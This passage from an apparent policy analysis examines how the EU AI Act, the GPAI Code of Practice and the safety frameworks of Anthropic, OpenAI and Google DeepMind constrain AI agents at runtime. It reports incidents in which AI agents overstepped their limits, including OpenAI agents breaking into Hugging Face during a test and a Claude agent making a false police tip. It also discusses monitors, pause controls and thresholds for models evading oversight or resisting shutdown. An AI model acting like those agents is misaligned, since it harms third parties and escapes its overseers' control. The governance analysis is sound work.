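The standards closest to runtime controls were further behind. Nannini and colleagues describe separate drafts on risk management, on cybersecurity, and on logging and human oversight, all of which were still confidential working documents in January 2026. The standards bodies hoped to finish them by the end of the year. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called on the Commission on 27 November to make the process more open.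 That would help providers, because they have about a year to build systems to rules whose details they may not have seen.

Official guidance has a similar gap. In May, the Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which help a provider work out whether its agent is high-risk but don't explain the duties that apply if it is. Bollard, King and colleagues (2026), in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*, note that guidance on those duties is to follow. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reported that the draft is not binding and that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year.

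### Do the rules fit agents?

The Act's text supports the Commission's view that its definitions already cover agents. It defines an AI system as one that operates with varying levels of autonomy and produces outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments, which describes an agent well. Nannini and colleagues agree, and think lawmakers deliberately left out a special category for agents, which avoids rewriting the definition whenever the technology changes.

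The critics mostly accept that the Act covers agents, but they doubt that duties written with other systems in mind will control agents. The Commission has not really answered that objection. It describes its thinking on agents as "only preliminary" and says the AI Office, its department for AI regulation, is monitoring developments and has invited bids for work on evaluating agents' safety.

Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that the Act's approach to oversight is ill-suited to systems meant to operate largely without people. The critics' clearest example is the stop function. *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026) explains that Article 14 treats halting a system as straightforward, although an agent may act faster than people can follow and do things that nobody can undo. Such an agent may have no clear safe state to return to.

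Suppose the recruitment agent misreads a job description and starts emailing 300 rejections. If a recruiter presses stop after 120, the agent halts and the other 180 applicants receive no email. The manufacturer can apologise to the first 120, but some may already have accepted other jobs. The stop button still limits the damage. The objection is that a provider could satisfy the wording of Article 14 and still leave the most harmful actions unguarded.

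Gardhouse and Oueslati also argue that the Act treats oversight as a matter of human attention, although control of an agent depends more on technical infrastructure such as anomaly detection and automatic logging. This criticism is only partly fair, because Article 12 requires automatic logging and Article 14 requires that overseers be able to detect anomalies. A provider could not comply just by assigning someone to monitor the system. The five articles do lack a general rule about what must happen just before an irreversible action.

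Some people read the Act as already requiring controls on each action an agent takes. In *Article 14 at runtime*, a discussion on a Commission website, Henri Sirkkavaara argued for a decision and a record for each action, with the riskiest actions referred to a person. Sirkkavaara promotes an open-source tool that produces such records. Remy Wehrung replied that companies should first justify why they gave an agent its permissions. Article 14 requires effective oversight while a system is in use, but it doesn't mention individual actions, and a provider could reasonably choose a different method. A harmonised standard could cover individual actions without a change in the law. Gardhouse and Oueslati put human oversight of autonomous agents first among the questions they want the standards to answer.

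Accuracy requirements also fit agents poorly. A provider can measure how often an image-recognition system labels pictures correctly because the correct labels are known. Gardhouse and colleagues contrast this with an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance, where officials must balance efficiency, fairness and local priorities, and no single answer is correct. They also describe an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude ran a small office shop. It found suppliers and managed stock competently, but sold metal cubes below cost and gave large discounts to employees who asked. An average accuracy score would not have shown the shop's owner where the agent would fail.

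The recruitment agent falls between these examples. Its provider could measure whether it reads qualifications correctly, but not whether its first-ranked candidate is the best. Robustness is more useful here, as Gardhouse and colleagues acknowledge, because a provider can test whether small changes to a CV produce large changes in rank.

The most serious legal problem may be an agent whose behaviour changes after sale. Agents can store memories and adjust to feedback without anyone installing new software. Suppose managers usually interview graduates of two universities, and the recruitment agent gradually learns to rank those graduates higher. It would then be applying a preference that its provider never tested.

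Whether the law regards this as a new system depends on whether it has undergone a "substantial modification". The Act defines that as a change after sale that the provider did not foresee or plan in its original assessment, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's purpose. If the provider had anticipated that the agent would learn managers' preferences, set limits on the learning and tested them, the change might fall within the original assessment. Otherwise, the agent may need a new assessment. Article 15 also requires providers of systems that keep learning to reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs feed back into later decisions, as could happen with the two universities.

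Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour changes in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. A provider that cannot tell what has changed cannot show that the agent still matches the one it assessed, or that its logs would reveal a substantial modification, as Article 12 requires. The conclusion concerns untraceable changes, so it does not rule out every agent that learns. It comes from an analysis of the law and draft standards, not from tests of agents, and a court might disagree about whether a new memory is a "change to an AI system".

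If they are right, the Act already limits agents more strictly than its stop-button requirement does, but only in high-risk uses. The provider of the recruitment agent could comply by switching off the agent's long-term memory, or by recording everything the agent learns and rechecking its rankings. Nannini and colleagues recommend that providers start with a full inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects. The server agent could drift in the same way, but the high-risk rules would not require anyone to detect the change.

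## What does EU law require of the models behind agents?

The AI Act's high-risk rules normally don't cover the manufacturer's server agent, but a separate part of the Act covers the language model inside it. That part applies to the company that develops the model, whatever job the agent does. Its rules are strictest for general-purpose models with systemic risk, which are highly capable models that could cause large-scale harm. Providers of these models must assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents, but the Act does not specify which runtime controls they must use.

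A software company that builds an agent on someone else's model usually has no duties under this part of the Act. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies a model becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

### How a model enters the strictest class

A general-purpose model can perform many different tasks competently, and other companies can build it into many products. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer a rough test. A model normally qualifies if it can produce language or turn text into images or video, and its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic).

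The European Commission's *Article 51* sets out two ways such a model can be classified as having systemic risk. The first is to have "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a hundred times the first figure, has such capabilities. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model passing that threshold or of learning that it will, which can be before training ends.

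The provider can argue that its model is not among the most advanced, but its duties continue while the Commission considers this. Under the guidelines, existing or planned safeguards count towards reducing a model's risks but do not take the model out of the class. A company therefore could not avoid these duties by putting an action gate on every agent that used its model.

The second route is designation, in which the Commission decides that a model has equivalent capabilities or impact. Annex XIII of the Act lists seven criteria for this decision, including the model's size, training data, number of users and results in evaluations. The evaluation criterion includes the model's autonomy, its ability to learn new tasks and the tools it can use. The Commission says that autonomy or tool use "can be decisive".

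Annex XIII sets no level of autonomy at which extra duties begin and no way to measure autonomy. It does set a number for reach, presuming a high impact on the EU market once a model is available to 10,000 registered business users there. *Recital 111* calls for an "overall assessment" of all the criteria, so the European Commission could designate a moderately autonomous model with millions of users and leave out a more autonomous one that few people used.

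A threshold would also be hard to apply to a model, because autonomy depends partly on the product that uses it. The same model might answer questions in one product and maintain servers overnight in another.

### The Code of Practice

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, the provider of a model with systemic-risk status must evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack. These duties are binding but very general. The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission endorsed in 2025, describes one detailed way to meet them.

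The Code's chapter on safety and security, available in full as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, follows a repeating cycle. Suppose a company that has signed the Code is preparing a new model for coding and server agents. It first identifies the systemic risks the model could create. It must always consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The Code describes loss of control as humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".

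The company then analyses each risk by testing the model, working through scenarios in which the harm could happen, and estimating how likely and severe the harm would be. It compares the results with limits it set in advance, leaving a safety margin in case its tests understated what the model can do. If the risks are acceptable, it may proceed. Otherwise, it must add safeguards, restrict or withhold the model as necessary, and go through the cycle again.

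The company must complete the full cycle before release and repeat it if its reasons for accepting the risks no longer hold, for example because the model has gained new tools. During development, it only has to run lighter tests, at points it chooses and justifies in its safety framework.

The third step comes closer to an autonomy threshold than anything in Annex XIII. For each of the four compulsory risks, a signatory must define measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached, and describe the safeguards that each tier would require. The Code lets companies decide which capabilities to measure and where to set the tiers. For loss of control, a company might set a tier at models that can run a server system for a week without help, or it could base the tier on another capability, such as evading oversight.

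An appendix lists the sources of risk that signatories must consider. These include capabilities such as operating autonomously, planning over long periods, using tools and evading human oversight. They also include tendencies such as "colluding" with other AI systems and acting without reasonable regard for the law. The list covers the model's surroundings too, including its access to tools, the level of human oversight and its interactions with other AI. OpenAI's agents displayed several of these at once in the Hugging Face break-in. But signatories only have to take the items into account, because the appendix sets no limit on any of them.

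Under Measure 5.1, safeguards must be appropriate and robust enough to withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them. The measure gives eight examples, including monitoring a model's inputs and outputs, training it to refuse certain requests, and releasing it to vetted users first. The seventh example is techniques for "safe ecosystems of AI agents", such as ways to identify models, special communication protocols and tools for monitoring incidents. Identification might have helped trace the OpenClaw agent's operator. The seventh example does not mention approval before an action or a means of stopping an agent.

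A signatory could also ignore the item, because Measure 5.1 presents its eight techniques only as "examples". Robustness itself is compulsory, since "including" introduces a minimum under the Code's glossary. The chapter separates compulsory results from optional methods throughout.

| Subject | What a signatory must do | What it may choose |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Assess the risk and set measurable tiers | Where the tiers lie |
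| Autonomy and tools | Consider them as sources of risk | How much of either to allow |
| Safeguards | Keep risks acceptable, using robust safeguards | Monitoring, filtering, staged release or something else |
| Monitoring after release | Gather information about risks, including from its own products that use the model | Logs, user reports or other methods |
| Cybersecurity | Achieve the listed objectives | A substitute for a listed measure, if it achieves the same objective |
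| Serious incidents | Report them by fixed deadlines | What corrective action to propose |

Most of this is a duty to achieve a result, one of the five kinds of mandate described earlier, and the company helps to define the result. The monitoring duty is meant to show whether the company's risk assessment still holds, so a company could comply by studying anonymised logs every month. It would not need a monitor that could pause an agent in the middle of a task.

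The reporting deadlines give signatories much less discretion. A signatory must send a first report within two days of learning that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. It has five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. OpenAI linked its alert to the Hugging Face intrusion on 20 July, so a report under the five-day rule would have been due by 25 July. The period starts when a company knows or reasonably suspects that its model was involved, so the deadline helps little when staff misread the early warnings.

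### What "voluntary" means

The duties in Article 55 apply to companies whether or not they sign the Code. A provider that does not follow the Code must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign any of it.

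OpenAI therefore mainly has to show the Commission that it has done what the Code describes. Meta has to explain its own method and persuade the Commission that it is good enough. That may take more work, but it leaves Meta freer to design its own tests and safeguards. Signatories have some freedom too, because under the Code, alternative methods with equal or better safety results deserve consideration. So none of the Code's safeguards is strictly mandatory, although every provider must do some risk assessment.

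Until August 2026, the Commission's AI Office also treated signatories as acting in good faith even if they had not yet carried out every commitment. Companies still have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

### What the Commission can now do

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to investigate model providers and fine them up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Since then, providers have also had to answer information requests and, where necessary, give access to their models, as EU technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen had explained (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*).

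The European Commission's *Article 93* adds powers over the models themselves. If an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, the Commission may request safeguards. Where necessary and appropriate, it may also ask a provider to restrict a model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it. Withdrawal could take a model away from every European company whose agents depend on it. It would not necessarily stop the provider from running the model in its own laboratory, because it is a power over the market. The shutdown order proposed in the American AI Kill Switch Act would more directly target the model's operation.

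Article 93 also lets the Commission make a specific runtime control binding on one company. Before requesting measures, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider of a systemic-risk model offers to adopt safeguards, the Commission can make that offer legally binding and close the matter. For example, OpenAI could offer its new 30-minute rule for severe alerts. If the Commission accepted, OpenAI could no longer drop the rule at will, but its competitors would not be bound by it.

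How often the Commission uses these powers will depend partly on staff. Soares reports that the AI Office had 145 employees in July, including 34 in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety. The Commission has proposed adding 38 employees, subject to the 2027 budget. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an AI-risk group, told Soares that the office should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models. *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (Bertuzzi, 2026) quotes Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group, who disagreed about priorities and warned against spending all enforcement resources on cyberattacks and loss of control at the expense of fundamental rights.

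The office can draw on a panel of 60 independent experts who can alert it to systemic risks, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October to discuss incidents in which companies had lost control of models.

### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The summer's break-ins gave the Commission its first major case. On 14 October, Virkkunen announced that the AI Office had sent requests for information to model providers. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the questions covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. One question was whether companies run their models in environments that the models cannot break out of. Virkkunen did not name the recipients, but *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) identified OpenAI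 and Anthropic. Both had already voluntarily supplied documents, which the AI Office had found insufficient.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays that proceedings could open in December or slip to January, and that the Commission wanted to know whether the breaches had affected organisations based in the EU. A spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. As of 6 December, the Commission had not announced a formal investigation.

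The companies may not have to defend their safeguards if the Act does not cover laboratory tests. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals, notes that Article 3(63) excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before their release from the definition of a general-purpose model. It adds that Article 2(8) puts such work outside the scope of the Act. On this reading, the developer of a model under test before release owes no duties under Article 55, even if the model breaks into another company's systems.

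People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Act gives this view some support, because Article 55 covers risks that stem from a model's "development" as well as from its sale and use. The Commission's guidelines go further by treating a model's life as starting with its large pre-training run, the main stage of training on huge amounts of data, and requiring providers to assess its risks continuously from then on. OpenAI and Anthropic accepted a similar principle when they signed the Code, under which risk management includes development before release, although a voluntary code cannot widen the Act's scope.

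The dispute may therefore depend on how each model was made and whether it was already on sale. Under the guidelines, everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run counts as the same model. If OpenAI's unreleased research model shared its pre-training with a product already on the European market, the Commission could treat the two as one and argue that the exemption had ended. The case for the exemption is much stronger if OpenAI trained the research model separately and never meant to sell it. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

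The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which could matter here. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny*, an article about medical AI, calls this boundary blurred. A company that deliberately gave its agents live internet access would find it harder to claim that its work stayed in the laboratory than a company whose agents escaped from a sandbox.

The other limit concerns agents that a company's own staff use. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a provider can place a model on the market by building the model into its own system and putting that system into service. Some purely internal uses are exempt, but not those of models with systemic risk. The Act might therefore cover an AI company's internal coding agent when it did not cover an experimental model. However, a company that used the agent only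 in California could argue that the agent had never reached the European market.

If the exemption does not apply, the Commission would still have to show that OpenAI or Anthropic managed its risks inadequately. Neither Article 55 nor the Code required a monitor that could pause a test automatically, so OpenAI's lack of one would be evidence of poor risk management but not a breach in itself.

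## Do developers' safety frameworks bind agents at runtime?

The EU's Code of Practice leaves signatories to set their own risk tiers in a safety framework, so much depends on what they commit to there. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a framework, but they make few firm commitments about what an agent may do while running. When a model reaches a threshold, the company mostly has to argue that the model is safe, protect it from theft or publish a report. OpenAI has built a strong runtime control for its internal agents, but it did so voluntarily and could remove it.

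American states have begun to give these frameworks legal force. California has required large developers to publish and follow one since January 2026, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect in January 2027. None of the three laws requires a specific runtime control.

### How the practice began

Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December. Google DeepMind dates its first version to 17 May 2024. Four days later, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies signed. Each company agreed to publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable without safeguards. The companies also agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its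 risks below those thresholds.

Many companies kept their promise to publish a safety framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve with one, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. The commitments set no penalty for companies that published nothing and appointed no authority to check whether companies obeyed their own thresholds. Anthropic and OpenAI have since weakened the promise not to develop a dangerous model by making allowances for less careful competitors.

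In September 2026 the White House obtained a newer set of promises from Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the companies signed a voluntary accord with four layers of oversight, including internal and external audits and scrutiny by company boards. The White House was considering whether to make the accord binding. Basu (2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

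### The thresholds closest to autonomy

The first version of Anthropic's safety policy tied stronger safeguards to "autonomous replication and adaptation", roughly a model's ability to copy itself, obtain resources and adjust to obstacles without human help. In October 2024 the company turned this threshold into a "checkpoint". If a model reached it, Anthropic would run more tests and prepare stronger safeguards faster, but no safeguard would start automatically. Anthropic had concluded that the level of autonomy it first chose did not justify the stronger safeguards.

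Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. Two of its four thresholds are relevant to agents. The first concerns misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend, in high-stakes settings. It covers systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that are at least moderately capable of acting on their own and concealing what they do. A system crosses the threshold when it could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely.

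This threshold combines independence with access and trust, so it fits how agents cause harm better than a measure of independence alone. However, it addresses catastrophic harm. Anthropic expects it to apply first to agents inside AI companies, which could interfere with the training of their successors or with the evidence about their safety. An agent that pays a manufacturer's invoices would fall far below the threshold, even if it emptied the company's bank account.

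The second threshold concerns AI that automates research. Anthropic will treat a model as having crossed it if the company's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically and automated research is a plausible cause.

Anthropic defines dramatic acceleration as double the normal rate of progress, meaning two years' progress in one year. If developers in a normal year use three times as much computing power and make their methods three times as efficient, the combined improvement is ninefold. A doubled rate would then mean an 81-fold improvement in one year (9 × 9), not an 18-fold one. Progress must also be at least twice as fast as the fastest that Anthropic has seen, over at least three generations of models, without a large contribution from AI.

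The July revision makes the threshold harder to reach in one case. If AI were doing much of the research but other factors slowed progress enough to keep the overall rate flat, Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed, reasoning that the trend might continue. That makes sense for a threshold meant to detect runaway self-improvement, but it also means that agents could do a large share of a laboratory's work, with wide access to its systems, without triggering it.

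Measuring whether a model has crossed the research threshold has been a persistent problem. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of the threshold, but added that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Five months later, the company still described the threshold as difficult to put into practice.

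The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) also focuses on AI research. It has two levels, High and Critical, for each of three kinds of risk: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches High for self-improvement when its effect equals that of giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. It reaches Critical when it can fully automate AI research, or when it helps produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months.

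OpenAI's framework treats autonomy separately and more lightly. It lists long-range autonomy as a "research category", a risk that OpenAI studies but has set no thresholds for. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reports that these categories also include a model's ability to evade safeguards, copy itself or prevent its own shutdown. The capabilities most relevant to controlling an agent therefore trigger no fixed response.

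Autonomy does matter to how the framework treats cybersecurity. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the company's first model at a Critical level. With suitable tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them "without a person guiding each step". The same skill would be less alarming under constant human direction, so autonomy is part of what makes the capability critical.

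Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, uses Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. The previous version, from September 2025, had separate levels for automated AI research and for misalignment. A model reached the first misalignment level when Google DeepMind could no longer rule out that the model's situational awareness and capacity for stealth would let it seriously undermine human control. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) highlighted this part of the framework.

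According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent analysis, the April 2026 version of the framework merged research and misalignment into one domain. The merger makes some sense because an agent that does a laboratory's research also has the best opportunity to undermine the laboratory's controls. Google DeepMind has no threshold for independence itself. Its 2025 framework described agency and tool use as "cross-cutting capabilities" that evaluators should examine for every kind of risk.

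### What a threshold triggers

If a model crosses Anthropic's misalignment threshold, the company commits mainly to disclosure. It promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months describing its models' capabilities and tendencies, its monitoring practices and the overall risk. The reports cover some models that only Anthropic's staff can use, including any that carry out large-scale research autonomously. If Anthropic concludes that such a model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed publicly, it must publish an analysis within 30 days.

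The policy does mention runtime controls, but in a separate column of recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says there that developers should make a strong argument that their AI will not carry out catastrophic sabotage, and that this argument will probably need some combination of restricted access, code review, monitoring and evidence about the model's behaviour. Anthropic expects to meet this standard but does not guarantee it.

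Anthropic's plan for automated research comes closer to a runtime control. The company intends to log all critical AI-development work and use AI to search the logs for security threats and worrying behaviour by people or models, a goal it calls "eyes on everything". This would give investigators far better evidence than they had after several of the 2026 incidents. But the plan does not require the system to block an action or pause an agent. The policy also describes the goals in its safety roadmap as "not hard commitments", though Anthropic will publicly grade its own progress towards them.

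A control that already exists gets only a little more protection. When a Risk Report describes a safeguard, Anthropic must either follow that description or record any change and report it, usually in a later Risk Report. Suppose a report said that an automated monitor could pause the company's coding agents. Anthropic could switch off the pausing function the following month and disclose this in the next report. It would have to make "a strong attempt" to ensure that a lasting change did not significantly increase the risk, but it would not need permission from anyone outside the company.

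OpenAI's framework uses firmer language. The company says it does not deploy a model at the High level until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At the Critical level, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. The safeguards depend on the kind of risk. For self-improvement, the High level requires security controls, which protect the model from theft but do little to restrain an agent that OpenAI is running. For cyberattacks, according to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the High level probably also requires safeguards against misalignment when OpenAI uses the model internally on a large scale. Monitoring is one way to meet that requirement, and evidence that the model follows instructions is another.

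Because OpenAI's framework distinguished deployment from development, a model rated High did not need the framework's safeguards while under development. OpenAI's most serious incident happened at that stage. In July, seven weeks before the company designated its first Critical model, its agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI could therefore have followed this part of its framework and still run the test without the monitoring that might have stopped the break-in.

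At the Critical level, version 2 comes closer to a firm stop than anything else in the three frameworks. It requires OpenAI to halt further development until OpenAI itself has worked out which safeguards would be sufficient. The halt applies to a development programme, not to a particular agent that has started to misbehave. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company began rewriting the framework in August 2026 because Astra was approaching the Critical level for cyberattacks. By 1 September, OpenAI had confirmed that Astra met the level and set out stronger safeguards for releasing it.

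Google DeepMind relies on a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. According to ConductAtlas' summary, *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, an internal governance body must approve the safety case before the company deploys a model broadly. Google DeepMind (2025) extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that reach its advanced AI-research levels. A safety case might rest on a runtime control, such as the automated monitoring of a model's written reasoning that earlier versions of the framework suggested as a first response to misalignment, but it could also rest on tests showing that the model lacks a dangerous ability. ConductAtlas adds that the company describes some of its monitoring tools as still under development.

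| | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, version 2 | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which threshold is closest to autonomy? | AI that could sabotage high-stakes work, or that automates AI research | AI that speeds up or automates AI research | AI that automates research or could undermine human control |
| What does it trigger? | Risk Reports, and goals for logging, security and testing | Security controls at High; a halt at Critical until OpenAI has set safeguards | A safety case |
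| Does the safeguard work at runtime? | Partly, through logging and AI review of the logs | Not for self-improvement, though monitoring is an option for cyber risks | Only if the safety case relies on such a control |
| Does it cover internal use? | Yes | Always at Critical, and in some cases at High | Yes, for large-scale use at advanced research levels |
| Who decides whether the safeguards are enough? | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive or a delegate, after internal advice | An internal governance body |

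### Who can waive or change the rules

At all three companies, the people who decide whether a safeguard is adequate work for the company that wants to use the model. At Anthropic, the chief executive makes the final decision with the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. If they justify going ahead largely because competitors' systems pose similar risks anyway, they need approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a role in the company's governance. The board can change the policy after consulting the trust, and Anthropic must publish the new version by the day it takes effect.

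Anthropic issued five versions of its safety framework between February and July 2026. Many of the changes were clarifications, and some increased oversight. An April amendment, for example, let the trust demand an outside review of a Risk Report. But because the company can make such changes without asking a legislature, its framework is a different kind of obligation from a law.

When Anthropic reviewed its first year under its safety policy, it found a minor lapse: it had finished one round of evaluations three days late. In the next version of the policy, it extended the permitted interval between evaluations from three months to six. Anthropic argued, plausibly, that the shorter interval had led to rushed tests and that the delay had posed minimal risk. An outside regulator might have accepted the same argument, but Anthropic did not need a regulator's approval to make the change.

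At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff recommends safeguards, and the chief executive or a delegate decides. A board committee can reverse the decision. Who holds responsibility below them was disputed in 2026. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), OpenAI replied that the team still existed.

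*OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) reports that the framework also lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protections. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards stricter than the competitor's. Even so, such a release could lower the standard that OpenAI's own agents have to meet.

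Google DeepMind updates its framework at least once a year. It added a section on governance in April, but the independent analysis of version 3.1 calls the section thin and finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement, with little external accountability.

### Why Anthropic gave up its promise to pause

Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if a model was about to reach the next capability level before adequate safeguards were ready, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI, a research group that studies AI governance. Even then, the commitment was somewhat flexible, because the 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company use interim measures that reduced the risk to an acceptable level if it could not immediately introduce the stricter safeguards a model needed.

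Anthropic (2026) announced a complete rewrite of its safety framework on 24 February. The new policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it "cannot commit" to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

Anthropic's stated reason is a collective action problem, in which companies acting separately get a worse result than they could by acting together. The total risk to society from AI depends on several companies. If one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It also said it had stopped listing specific safeguards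 for future models partly because such lists had proved too rigid.

Anthropic's remaining promises depend on what its competitors do. If it has a model that crosses its research threshold, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. It will also delay if every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument and Anthropic cannot yet match their precautions. The company admits it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies. Neither promise covers the case Anthropic considers likely, in which several companies are close in capability and some of them are careless.

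Critics objected to the change itself as well as to the new text. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi wrote that the rewrite broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. A promise to pause is most valuable when pausing would hurt the developer most, and this one ended before that situation arose. Anthropic may still be right about the consequences of pausing alone. If so, voluntary promises are least dependable when competition is most intense, which is also a reason to bind every company at once. Anthropic accepts much of this, since its policy says the best way to implement its recommendations is probably for third parties to govern all relevant developers.

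Anthropic can still pause when it chooses. On 30 November 2026 it said it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Its chief executive explained the reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), but called a halt to AI development "infeasible and undesirable". He proposed laws requiring risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the companies, and limits on the speed of AI self-improvement.

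The pause shows that a company may do more than it has promised. But it does not restrain agents at runtime, because holding back a release does not by itself stop staff from using the model internally.

### OpenAI's control over its own agents

The collective action argument is weaker for runtime controls than for pauses, because a company can monitor its agents and keep working. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power it needs (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). That is a serious burden for a company short of chips, and a competitor without the monitoring would have an advantage, but pausing while others advance would set the company back much more.

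In November 2026, OpenAI's *Control Room* described a central system that tracks models' work across the company's research infrastructure, including agents' work in training and evaluation. The system can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

In OpenAI's Control Room system, monitoring models read the reasoning and actions of the model they supervise. When they find a problem, they can raise an alert or, if the risk is high enough, pause the task themselves. After a pause, Control Room marks the task as stopped, and the software that runs the model refuses the task's next request. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, the system covers all of OpenAI's research on its most advanced models, and the company is extending it to other research.

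If Control Room fails, or if someone turns it off or tampers with it, the models it covers stop producing output until it is working again. This default is sensible because a breakdown cannot leave an agent running without the control. However, a fault in Control Room could interrupt legitimate research across the company, which is easier to accept in a laboratory than in a hospital or a bank that depends on an agent.

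A limit of 35 seconds would have helped in the Hugging Face case, where weeks passed between the first warning and the end of the test. It would be too slow to prevent a single quick action such as Claude's false police tip, so OpenAI also needs restrictions that apply before the agent acts. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes several layers, including sandboxes during research, close monitoring of internal use, and safeguards that block harmful activity in products.

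Outsiders have examined some of this work. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026), published in October, METR reported gaps in the monitoring that OpenAI was using in July. OpenAI replied in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) that it now monitors every evaluation and every run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. Voluntary oversight worked well here, since OpenAI invited scrutiny that no law required and then expanded its monitoring. But METR could examine the system only because OpenAI gave it access, and a company with weaker controls would have more reason to refuse.

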